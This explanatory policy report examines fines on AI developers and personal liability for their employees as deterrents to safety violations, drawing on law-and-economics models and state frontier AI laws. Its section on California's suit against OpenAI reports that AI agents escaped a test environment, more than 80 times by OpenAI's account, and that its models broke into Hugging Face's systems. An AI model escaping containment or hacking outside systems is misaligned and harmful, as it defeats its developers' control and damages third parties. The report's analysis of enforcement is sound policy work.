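# Personal liability for employees alongside fines on firms as a deterrent to AI safety violations

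## Who can be punished when an AI developer breaks a safety rule

Personal liability for employees means that the state punishes people who took part in a company's violation of the law, either alongside the company or instead of it. Governments have long used it against price-fixing, pollution and financial fraud, and in 2026 members of the US Congress proposed it for employees of companies that develop artificial intelligence. Many people want violators punished simply because they deserve it. The economic argument is narrower and holds that punishment deters violations. A company acts only through its staff, so a person who expects to be punished may refuse to commit a violation even when the company would profit from it.

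The safety rules apply mostly to frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study, and the penalties fall on companies. The rules are fairly similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine American and international frameworks and lists four obligations common to all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks.

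Two federal bills, neither of which is law, would go further and threaten people with prison. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in the autumn of 2026, would make developers criminally and civilly liable for some hacking by their AI agents. The announcement came a few months after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies must develop responsibly "or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.

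### The company, the individual and the sanctions for each

*Enforcement of Regulations against Corporations*, a free law textbook from Open Casebook, explains that in criminal law a company cannot have a guilty mind of its own and no court can lock it up. The state can only fine the company, exclude it from a market, or withdraw its licence where the law requires one. California's frontier AI act does not require a licence to develop models, so a regulator there has none to withdraw.

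The state can punish an employee more severely than the employer can. Personal sanctions are the fines, industry bans and prison terms that the state imposes on an individual, while an employer's discipline is limited to measures such as dismissal and the loss of a bonus. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) points out that dismissal hurts less when the employee has other job opportunities, as senior staff at an AI laboratory presumably do. The company can also sue the employee, but it can collect only the assets it finds. The state can threaten jail for an unpaid fine, which gives the offender a reason to use up savings and borrow from relatives.

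Prison can punish people beyond what they can pay. But while a fine only moves money from one party to another, a prison term takes up years of the prisoner's life, and the state must pay for their upkeep. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) therefore recommend using fines first, up to the limit of the offender's wealth, and adding prison only where the extra deterrence prevents enough harm to justify it.

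Besides deterring violations, bans and lost licences remove people from positions in which they could do harm, an effect economists call incapacitation. Disqualifying a reckless driver makes the roads safer even if the threat of disqualification deterred nobody. A penalty meant to deter has to be larger when offenders are seldom caught, but the right length for a ban meant only to incapacitate depends on how dangerous the person remains, regardless of how likely they were to be caught.

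Under current American law, individuals are rarely punished for a company's violation. Officers and directors are normally liable only if they took a direct part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their duty to supervise, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners. In criminal cases, prosecutors typically must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully. The legal site Just Security argues that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield its creators by making this harder to prove.

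### Vicarious liability, strict liability and negligence

Vicarious liability is a firm's liability for wrongs its employees commit in their work. If a courier runs a red light on her delivery round and hits a parked car, her employer is liable for the repair, even if it hired and trained her carefully. If she had hit the car while using the van on a Sunday to move a friend's sofa, the company would probably owe nothing, because employers are vicariously liable only for wrongs within the scope of employment (Geistfeld, 2024).

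In the United States the same principle extends to crime. The Supreme Court held in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad, that Congress could attribute an agent's act to the company and punish the company for it. Federal prosecutors must show that the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the firm. English law is narrower. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that the person who acted must have been a senior manager acting within their authority. A junior engineer's crime could therefore make an American company criminally liable but not an English one.

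Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm or a breach however careful it was. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even after taking every known precaution. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants legislators to apply strict liability to frontier AI. One of its arguments is that victims cannot see the evidence needed to prove carelessness, because it is inside the developers' laboratories.

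Under a negligence rule, the contractor pays only if they took less care than required, for instance by setting off the charge without the usual blast mats. The standard is usually "reasonable care", and a jury decides what that means. A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by writing a specific rule, such as a speed limit, and treating a breach as proof of carelessness. The legal-affairs site Lawfare describes both approaches in a discussion of AI developers.

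Strict liability is simpler for courts to apply than negligence because they need to measure only the harm. Under a negligence rule, a court must also decide how much care was right and how much the defendant took, which is hard with a new technology. But a negligence rule spares people who behaved well, and that matters most when the sanction is prison. Its drawback is that it doesn't discourage people from doing more of a risky activity, provided they are careful. For example, negligence gives a careful driver no reason to drive less, because the driver owes nothing for accidents. Strict liability does, because the driver must pay for any harm they cause, and driving more makes accidents more likely.

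Vicarious and strict liability are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. An executive who orders a fraud commits an intentional crime, but shareholders who knew nothing of it still pay the company's fine, so for them the fine works like strict liability. Legislators can soften this. *Corporate Criminal Law and Organization Incentives* (Garoupa, 2000) distinguishes three regimes: the firm pays whenever an employee offends, it pays only if it breached a duty itself, or, in a composite regime, it always pays but pays less if it did its duty. A reduction for monitoring, reporting or cooperating is called mitigation.

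### The expected penalty

The expected penalty is the sanction multiplied by the probability that it is imposed. If illegal parking carries a $100 fine and wardens catch one offender in five, the expected penalty is $20. A driver who would otherwise pay $30 for a garage then saves money, on average, by parking illegally. Doubling the fine raises the expected penalty to $40, which makes the garage cheaper. Doubling the number of wardens would have the same effect if it doubled the chance of a ticket, but at greater public expense.

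Jeremy Bentham set out the essentials of this reasoning in 1789, and Gary Becker put it into modern economic terms in 1968. The central formula sets the fine at *h/p*, where *h* is the harm from a violation and *p* is the probability of a sanction. If a violation does $1,000 of harm and the state punishes a quarter of violators, the fine should be $4,000, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. People facing that fine will violate the rule only when they gain more than the harm they cause.

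That last feature is better suited to parking rules than to rules meant to prevent catastrophes. A legislature that makes a safety test compulsory has usually decided that developers should run it every time, even when a launch is very lucrative. The sanction must then exceed the violator's *gain* divided by the probability of punishment, whatever the size of the harm.

Multiplying the penalty by its probability simplifies deterrence in two ways. First, it uses the true probability of a sanction, but people act on the probability they believe in, so a regulator's new inspectors deter nobody until people hear about them. Second, it treats a 10% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000. Shareholders with money spread over many companies may consider the two equivalent, but a manager who could lose the family home probably fears the 10% chance more.

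The state must also choose whether to punish a dangerous act itself or wait until it causes harm. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's 2008 survey, the state can fine a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank or for a resulting spill. The fine for the tank can be much smaller because it only needs to match the *expected* harm, so the offender is more likely to be able to pay it. But setting this fine requires estimating how dangerous the tank was, whereas the harm from a spill can be measured afterwards.

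For frontier AI, the case is stronger for punishing the act itself rather than only the resulting harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. No employee could pay for harm on that scale afterwards, and some companies could not either.

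### Three kinds of safety duty

How well a sanction works depends on how easily an outsider can tell that someone broke the rule, and this varies a good deal among AI safety duties.

Some safety rules impose duties that are easy to check, such as filing a report, publishing a document or running a required test. Under the California act, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). People may argue over whether an event was a "critical safety incident", but once that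 is settled, a regulator can check whether the report arrived on time.

California's act requires a large developer to write its own framework, covering among other things how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and to comply with it. The act doesn't list any tests, but a company that promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release then has a legal duty to run it, and its compliance can be checked. A vaguer promise creates a vaguer duty, so a company's lawyers have some reason to prefer vague promises.

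Honesty duties forbid false statements to a regulator or the public. California law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A penalty therefore depends on what the speaker knew and had reason to think, as well as on whether the statement was false. Emails and test logs, if they exist, often show this.

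Judgement duties require something like reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The Hawley–Murphy bill would impose one by making developers liable for failing to put "reasonable safeguards" against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agent could do. California's legislators mention "due care" only in the opening findings of their act, which sets no penalty for failing to take it. Informed people can disagree about whether a developer met such a standard, and research may change the answer within months.

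### A release manager and a required test

An invented example lets us compare sanctions in numbers. A frontier developer must run a month-long test for dangerous capabilities before it releases a new model. One employee, the release manager, decides when to release the model and can skip the test.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Firm's gain from releasing a month early | $200 million |
| Manager's bonus for the early release | $2 million |
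| Manager's total wealth | $10 million |
| Chance that the regulator finds out unaided | 10% |
| Chance that the regulator finds out if the firm monitors itself | 40% |

Internal monitoring means the firm's own testing, logging, audits and investigations. It makes violations more likely to be discovered because it leaves records that outside investigators can obtain. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that discovery always leads to a sanction.

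The manager's choice concerns a checkable duty, because the test either took place or did not. If the manager also told the regulator that the test was complete, a duty of honesty would apply too. If the rule instead required only "adequate" testing and the manager cut the test from four weeks to one, the case would depend on a judgement about whether one week was enough.

The firm does better by running the test if its expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $200 million. A $300 million fine is too small because the expected penalty is only $30 million if the regulator works alone and $120 million if the firm monitors itself. The manager's threshold is only $2 million, but a fine cannot take more than the manager has. A prison term counts as a penalty equal to the amount the manager would pay to avoid it.

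Both thresholds matter because either party can lead the test to be skipped. A manager who faces no penalty may skip it to earn the bonus, even against the firm's wishes, and a firm that faces none may reward the manager enough to outweigh the personal risk. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) divides the lawmaker's problem into how to split liability between the firm and its agents and how to structure the firm's share. The structure matters in the example because the firm decides whether to monitor, which affects the odds that it and its manager are caught. The lawmaker needs to find a mix of sanctions that makes both the firm and the manager prefer to run the test.

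## What fines on the firm can and cannot deter

If a firm cares only about average profit, a fine deters it when the fine exceeds the firm's gain divided by *p*, the probability of paying the fine. In the example, the firm gains $200 million by skipping the test and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out on its own, so the fine must exceed $200 million / 0.10 = $2 billion. If the firm monitors itself, the chance rises to 40%, so a fine above $500 million is enough.

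The factor 1/*p* is called the probability multiplier, and when *p* is low, a small change in *p* changes the multiplier a lot. We have assumed that discovery always leads to a sanction. If the regulator wins only half its cases, the probability of a sanction falls from 10% to 5% and the necessary fine doubles to $4 billion. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for AI developers.

A fine meant to make the firm bear the harm should equal the expected harm divided by *p*, the probability that the firm is fined. Suppose *p* is 10% and skipping the test adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $500 million, so the fine should be $5 billion. But experts could easily disagree about the danger by a factor of five. If the added chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the fine falls to $1 billion, and the firm would skip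 the test and risk the fine.

The gain is easier to estimate, since the firm has its own revenue forecasts, but it may be much larger than one month's sales. As Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the first company to release a very capable model may win lasting market share and easier access to capital. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer to slow down. If being first were worth $1 billion to the firm in the example, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it.

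### Fines under current law

The fines in American frontier AI laws are far smaller than this. Under California's law as enacted, a large developer owes up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

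New York's RAISE Act covers the same four failures. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, starting January 1, 2027. Illinois has the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins, and its law takes effect on the same day. In its comparison of the three states, AEI considers their emphasis on mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

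Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

The table applies each maximum to the example, leaving aside any mitigation for firms that monitor themselves.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Expected penalty at 10% | Expected penalty at 40% |
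|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| EU, developer with $30 billion turnover | $900 million | $90 million | $360 million |
| Firm's gain from skipping the test | | $200 million | $200 million |

Better detection would not make the state fines an effective deterrent. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a registry of them, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Auditors may well catch more violations, but even if the state caught every one, the firm would pay $1 million and keep $199 million. The European maximum is large enough to deter this firm only if it monitors itself.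 At a 10% chance of discovery, 3% of turnover reaches the $2 billion needed to deter only for a company with turnover of at least about $67 billion.

Small fines can deter violations that are easy to see and save little money. For example, anyone can check whether a developer has published its safety framework, so the probability of discovery is close to 100%, and writing one probably costs a large developer less than $1 million. Small fines are much less likely to deter a developer from privately skipping a safety test, which is hard to detect and can be lucrative.

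Legislators considered larger penalties and dropped them. Amendments to the California bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before it passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, those caps would be $100 million and $300 million. Neither would have deterred the firm in the example, even with a 40% chance of discovery.

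### Counting violations

Because the limit on fines applies "per violation", the maximum total rises with the number of violations, and one skipped test could produce several. The firm breaks its own framework, publishes a report that lacks the required results, and makes a false statement if it claims to have followed the framework. These three violations could cost $3 million in California. They could cost $7 million in New York and another $7 million in Illinois if courts there treat the second and third as "subsequent" violations. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is $1.7 million of the $17 million total, less than 1% of the gain.

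Counting violations by the day would raise the total further, but California's frontier act doesn't say whether a violation that lasts a month counts once or 30 times. A neighbouring provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation for certain AI providers and treats each day as a separate violation. A developer's lawyers could argue that legislators would have written daily counting into the frontier act if they had wanted it.

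The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would impose penalties of up to $1 million per day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A violation would have to last 2,000 days, about five and a half years, before the maximum penalty reached $2 billion.

Penalties can be much larger when they are counted per victim. California's Assembly Bill 2 exposes social media companies to penalties of up to $1 million for each child they negligently harm, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, so a company that harmed 2,000 children could face up to $2 billion. Counting by victim doesn't work well for a skipped safety test, which may create a grave risk without yet harming anyone.

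### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The state sued under its ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a whole community. Both laws are older and broader than the frontier act. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while testing them and missed signs that AI agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI allegedly learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

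California is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also seeks disgorgement, which means giving up the profits from misconduct. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the state can add up to 100 others it has not yet identified.

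The civil penalties could be very small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Penalties of $2 billion would require 400,000 violations by each defendant, which is conceivable only if the court counted something like each person who read a misleading safety statement as a separate violation.

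Disgorgement has no such limit, but it only weakly deters hidden violations, because an offender has to return the gain only if caught. In the example, a 10% chance of returning $200 million costs the firm $20 million on average. The state must also show which profits came from the misconduct, and that may be hard when the misconduct happened during research.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

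The case may also make detection look easier than it is. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. A skipped test has no victim to complain, so a regulator is less likely to hear of it.

### Harms larger than the firm

Raising the fine adds deterrence only up to the amount the firm can pay. Steven Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyses what happens when a party is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full sanction. A firm with $100 billion in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. Catastrophes of this size have happened. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

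Shavell also showed that the problem is worse under strict liability than under a negligence rule. Suppose the $100 billion firm has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a safety measure costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, so it's well worth buying. Under strict liability, though, the firm can lose only its $100 billion, so the measure would cut its expected annual loss from $200 million to $100 million, saving the firm less than the measure costs.

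Under a negligence rule that requires the measure, the firm avoids all liability by buying it. That saves the firm the whole $200 million, so it buys the measure. This advantage depends on courts judging care correctly, and it disappears if the measure costs too much. At $300 million, the firm would refuse it under either rule, although society would still gain.

Fines for dangerous acts have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the probability multiplier increases them. The engrossed text of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, treats a developer as large once its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer just above that threshold would need four years' revenue to pay a $2 billion fine.

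### Remedies aimed at the firm

Under what Friedman calls shared residual liability, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest, in shares that reflect how risky each of them is. American states already use a similar scheme for insurance, in which insurers pay into a fund that covers an insolvent competitor's customers. Sharing liability would give developers a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on audits.

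One objection to making competitors pay for a firm's disasters is that the firm may take more risks. Friedman's main answer is to make competitors pay only after the responsible firm has exhausted its own assets, so that it still loses everything. A firm that can already escape part of its liability through bankruptcy gains nothing more from this arrangement. The public currently bears the liability that the firm can't cover, and competitors are better placed than the public to object to a reckless firm.

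Even under this scheme, five developers worth $100 billion each could pay at most half the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. They might also struggle to tell whether a rival had skipped a test. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters (a measure of a model's size) and AI revenue, but none of these falls when a developer tests more carefully. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find the first firm liable.

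A second remedy is to make that finding easier. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Victims could sue without proving a defect, and developers could not argue in defence that the AI model acted on its own. Developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

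The bill would also hold every frontier developer in a model's chain of development liable for the full damages, so victims could collect from any developer that is solvent. That does not help when a single company built the model. Strict liability for harm also gives a firm that can't pay the damages too little reason to take care, and a firm that skips a test owes nothing if no harm results.

Regulators could also order a developer to withdraw a model. The firm would lose business, so the order can hurt even a company with little cash. If skipping a test gains the firm one month on the market, worth $200 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the omission, a withdrawal of more than ten months would make skipping the test unprofitable. At a 40% chance, the threshold would be two and a half months.

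The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. American officials have improvised with export controls. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used them in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites legal scholars who consider this kind of executive action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would allow emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk, with a process for review, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X.

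A withdrawal order harms customers who depend on the model, so officials may be reluctant to keep it in force for ten months. It also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Taking a product off the market would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from experimental models inside OpenAI's own research environment.

### Who bears the fine

A fine on the firm falls first on its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the violation. At AI companies, many shareholders are employees. If staff, including the engineers who wanted to run the test, own a fifth of the developer in the example, they bear $400 million of a $2 billion fine. A fine large enough to threaten the company also puts jobs at risk, so judges or officials may be reluctant to impose it, and firms that expect this leniency will be less deterred.

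Fining firms can still be justified, because shareholders also receive the profit from a violation. If they never bore the penalty, they would have little reason to appoint careful directors. But a fine that causes shareholders large losses may have little effect on the person who decides whether to run a safety test.

Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion and the release manager owns 0.005% of it, or $5 million in shares, which is half their wealth. The manager's share of a $2 billion fine is $100,000, and at a 10% chance of discovery the expected loss is $10,000. Their share of the firm's $200 million gain is also $10,000, so the two cancel out and the manager's expected net gain is the $2 million bonus for releasing early.

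A firm that fears the fine can stop paying that bonus or dismiss a manager who skips the test, but it has to find out first. By the time a regulator acts, the manager may have spent the money or moved to a competitor.

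## Why add personal sanctions, and how much the firm should then pay

A firm that must pay for the harm its staff cause has good reason to make them careful. It can reward safe work and dismiss people who cause accidents. But it can't take more from an employee than their pay and any other assets it can collect, which may be far less than the harm they could cause. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) work out when this limit matters and how much the firm should pay if the state also punishes the employee.

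### A $500,000 accident

Polinsky and Shavell imagine a worker who may cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm to outsiders. The risk is 4% a year if the worker is careless and 1% if the worker is careful. Being careful takes effort equivalent to $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. The firm is strictly liable for the harm. It can see whether an accident happens but not how careful the worker is, and the most it can do to punish the worker for an accident is withhold the year's wage.

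The worker takes the job only if it offers $30,000 on average after the $2,000 cost of care. A careful worker has a 99% chance of collecting the wage, so the wage must be $32,323. At that wage, a careless worker has a 96% chance of collecting it and doesn't spend the $2,000, which comes to $31,030 on average, so the worker chooses to be careless. Care lowers the risk of an accident by only three percentage points, so spending $2,000 on it makes sense only for someone who would lose at least $2,000 / 0.03, or about $66,700, in an accident, which is more than twice the wage.

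Now suppose the state fines the worker $100,000 after an accident, taking savings that the employer could not reach. The firm has to raise the wage to $33,333, because even a careful worker wants compensation for a 1% risk of the fine. A careless worker would expect only $28,000 after accounting for the fine, so the worker takes care. A fine of $34,000 would have been just enough to make the worker take care.

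Each worker makes one unit of the product a year, and competition forces the firm to sell it at cost. The table shows how the price depends on who pays what.

| After an accident | Worker's choice | Expected wages | Expected damages | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm owes $500,000 | Careless | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Firm owes $500,000, worker owes $100,000 | Careful | $33,000 | $5,000 | $38,000 |
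| Firm owes $400,000, worker owes $100,000 | Careful | $33,000 | $4,000 | $37,000 |

A unit made carefully costs society $37,000: $30,000 for the work, $2,000 for the care and $5,000 for the expected harm. A price of $38,000 is too high, because the firm pays the worker's expected fine of $1,000 through the wage and then pays for the same harm again in damages. As a result, some customers who value the product at more than $37,000 will not buy it. Reducing the firm's liability by the amount of the fine solves this.

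The firm gains from the fine on its worker because its costs fall from $50,000 to $38,000 a unit, even if its own liability stays the same. A firm that bears the full cost of accidents should therefore welcome personal fines when its own discipline is too weak.

### When liability on the firm is enough

The general version of the model uses these symbols. Polinsky and Shavell write *p* for the accident risk, but this report uses *r* to avoid confusion with the probability of a sanction.

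| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *h* | Harm from an accident |
| *x* | Cost of the right amount of care |
| *r* | Risk of an accident when the employee takes that care |
| *k* | Average pay, after the cost of care, needed to attract the employee |
| *y* | Assets the employer can collect from the employee, apart from wages |
| *f* | Fine on the employee |
| *d* | Damages the firm pays |

To give the employee the right incentive, the firm must make them worse off by *h* when an accident happens. The most it can do after an accident is pay nothing and collect *y*. Pay in a year without an accident must then be *h* − *y*. A careful employee receives that amount with probability 1 − *r*, loses *y* with probability *r*, and spends *x* on care, which averages out at (1 − *r*)*h* − *y* − *x*. If this is more than *k*, the firm is paying more than it needs to attract staff. Liability on the firm alone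 therefore produces the right amount of care, without overpaying anyone, when

*y* ≥ (1 − *r*)*h* − *x* − *k*.

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a harm of $1 million, an accident risk of 1%, care costing $1,000 and necessary pay of $50,000. The right-hand side is then $990,000 − $1,000 − $50,000 = $939,000. If the employer can take less than $939,000 from an employee, the employee will take too little care, however heavily the state fines the firm.

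The real shortfall is probably larger, because the condition assumes the employer always knows whom to blame. An employee may hide a mistake or work in a team where nobody can tell who made it. If the employer identifies the culprit only half the time, the loss it imposes must be twice as large to have the same effect.

A state fine on an employee helps only because the state can collect assets that the employer can't. If both could take the same amount, the fine would merely replace the employer's discipline, and Polinsky and Shavell prove that it would bring no benefit.

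### The offset rule

The price calculation generalises to *f* + *d* = *h*. The employee's fine (*f*) and the firm's damages (*d*) should together equal the harm (*h*), so the firm's liability should fall by whatever its employee pays (the offset rule).

The firm and the employee should pay more in total when some violators escape punishment. If the state punishes only half of all accidents, the total should be the harm divided by the probability of punishment, or *h*/*p* = $500,000 / 0.5 = $1 million. An employee with $100,000 would pay all $100,000, and the firm would pay the remaining $900,000. This assumes that the state always catches both of them or neither. If it catches the firm more often than the employee, their expected payments (each payment multiplied by the probability of having to make it) should add up to the $500,000 harm.

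Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, similarly found that fining both a firm and its environmental manager for the full damage from pollution would lead to too much precaution. They also found that fining just one of them can give both the right incentives, provided that the fine is the right size, whoever owes it can pay, and the firm can see how carefully the manager works and adjust the manager's pay accordingly. If the state fines the firm, the firm passes the fine on to the manager through lower pay. If the state fines the manager, the manager demands higher pay from a firm that runs a riskier operation, which passes the cost to the firm.

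When pay responds to neither the manager's care nor the firm's safety decisions, neither side can pass the cost of a fine to the other through pay, so the state has to fine both. Segerson and Tietenberg give several reasons why pay may not respond. Managers cannot watch every daily decision, a wage contract may fix pay in advance, and damage may appear only after the person responsible has left. The last seems likely at an AI developer, where staff change employers often and a skipped test may be discovered years later, if at all.

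### Why a larger fine on the firm does not help

In the basic model, fining the firm more does not make careless employees more careful. A firm that owes $500,000 for each accident already withholds the whole wage. If the state doubles the firm's liability to $1 million, the worker still loses only the wage and is still careless, while the price of the product rises from $50,000 to $70,000.

The model rules out an *average* payment above the harm, which is consistent with the advice to divide the harm by the probability of a sanction. That division raises individual fines above the harm only to make up for the violations that go unpunished. A firm that pays $1 million for half of its $500,000 accidents pays $500,000 per accident on average.

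However, a firm can pay above the market rate so that staff have more to lose if it dismisses them. The worker in the example would need a wage of about $66,700 to take care without a state fine. That would raise the firm's costs to $71,000 a unit, so it prefers a careless worker at $50,000 a unit. It would prefer the careful worker only if its liability exceeded $1.2 million, and the product would then cost more than $78,000, over twice its true cost.

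Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, studied this possibility with the example of an operator at a nuclear power plant. The market wage is $50,000, but the plant's owner may pay $70,000 because an operator afraid of losing a $70,000 job is more careful. Society might do better still if the operator earned $120,000, since the extra pay moves money from the firm to the operator at no cost to society. This is a reason to set the firm's liability above the harm. But the high wage also pushes the price of electricity above its true cost, which is a reason to set liability below the harm.

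Either effect can be larger. To tell which, a court would need to know how care affects accident risk and how demand responds to price, and it seldom knows either. Higher liability would also make already careful staff overly cautious. Shavell concludes that liability equal to the harm is probably best in ordinary cases, and notes that the state can influence employees more directly through criminal sanctions.

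### Punishing only the careless

In the example, the worker pays the fine after any accident, even if the worker took proper care. Polinsky and Shavell instead recommend holding workers liable only for negligence, while keeping the firm strictly liable.

As with a firm that can't pay for a catastrophe, a negligence rule deters workers with limited wealth more effectively, because those who take care owe nothing. In the example, it lowers the smallest fine that deters from $34,000 to about $25,800. A worker with $30,000 in savings couldn't pay the higher fine in full, so only the negligence rule would deter them.

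Everyone now takes care, so nobody pays the fine and there is nothing to offset. The firm should therefore owe the full $500,000, which gives the correct price of $37,000. If the firm too were liable only for negligence, it would owe nothing for accidents caused by careful staff. The price would then leave out the $5,000 of expected harm and drop to $32,000, so people would buy too much of a dangerous product.

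The recommendation depends on courts being able to tell how careful the employee was. When a duty calls for judgement, courts will sometimes punish employees who complied with it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that such errors weaken the case for personal sanctions.

### When prison is worth its cost

A fine can take only what the employee has, so the state may need to threaten prison. Let *b* be the assets the state can take from the employee, *t* the amount the employee would pay to avoid the prison term, and *αt* the cost of the term to society. Polinsky and Shavell show that the firm should then pay

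*h* + *αt* − *b* − *t*.

The firm should pay all the costs that result from the accident, including the cost of imprisonment, minus whatever the employee bears. Suppose the harm is $1 million, the employee pays a $100,000 fine and would pay $200,000 to avoid prison, and the state spends $150,000 on imprisoning them. If society's costs include the prisoner's suffering, the social cost of imprisonment, *αt*, is $350,000 and the firm should pay $1.05 million. If they don't, *αt* is $150,000 and the firm should pay $850,000. If the employee were fined but not imprisoned, the firm should pay $900,000.

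Segerson and Tietenberg are more pessimistic about prison under strict liability. If the same $1 million harm leads to a prison term that costs the employee $500,000 and the state $200,000, the accident costs society $1.7 million, but the employee bears only $500,000. Doubling the term would widen the gap, raising the employee's loss to $1 million and society's to $2.4 million. The gap can close only if a conviction does enough damage to the employee's reputation, damage that Segerson and Tietenberg count as a cost to the employee but not to society. For that to happen, each extra year in prison must add more to this reputational loss than to the state's prison bill.

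Polinsky and Shavell show that prison can improve on fines alone when it is cheap enough. This is compatible with Segerson and Tietenberg's finding that, under strict liability, prison usually can't produce the ideal amount of care.

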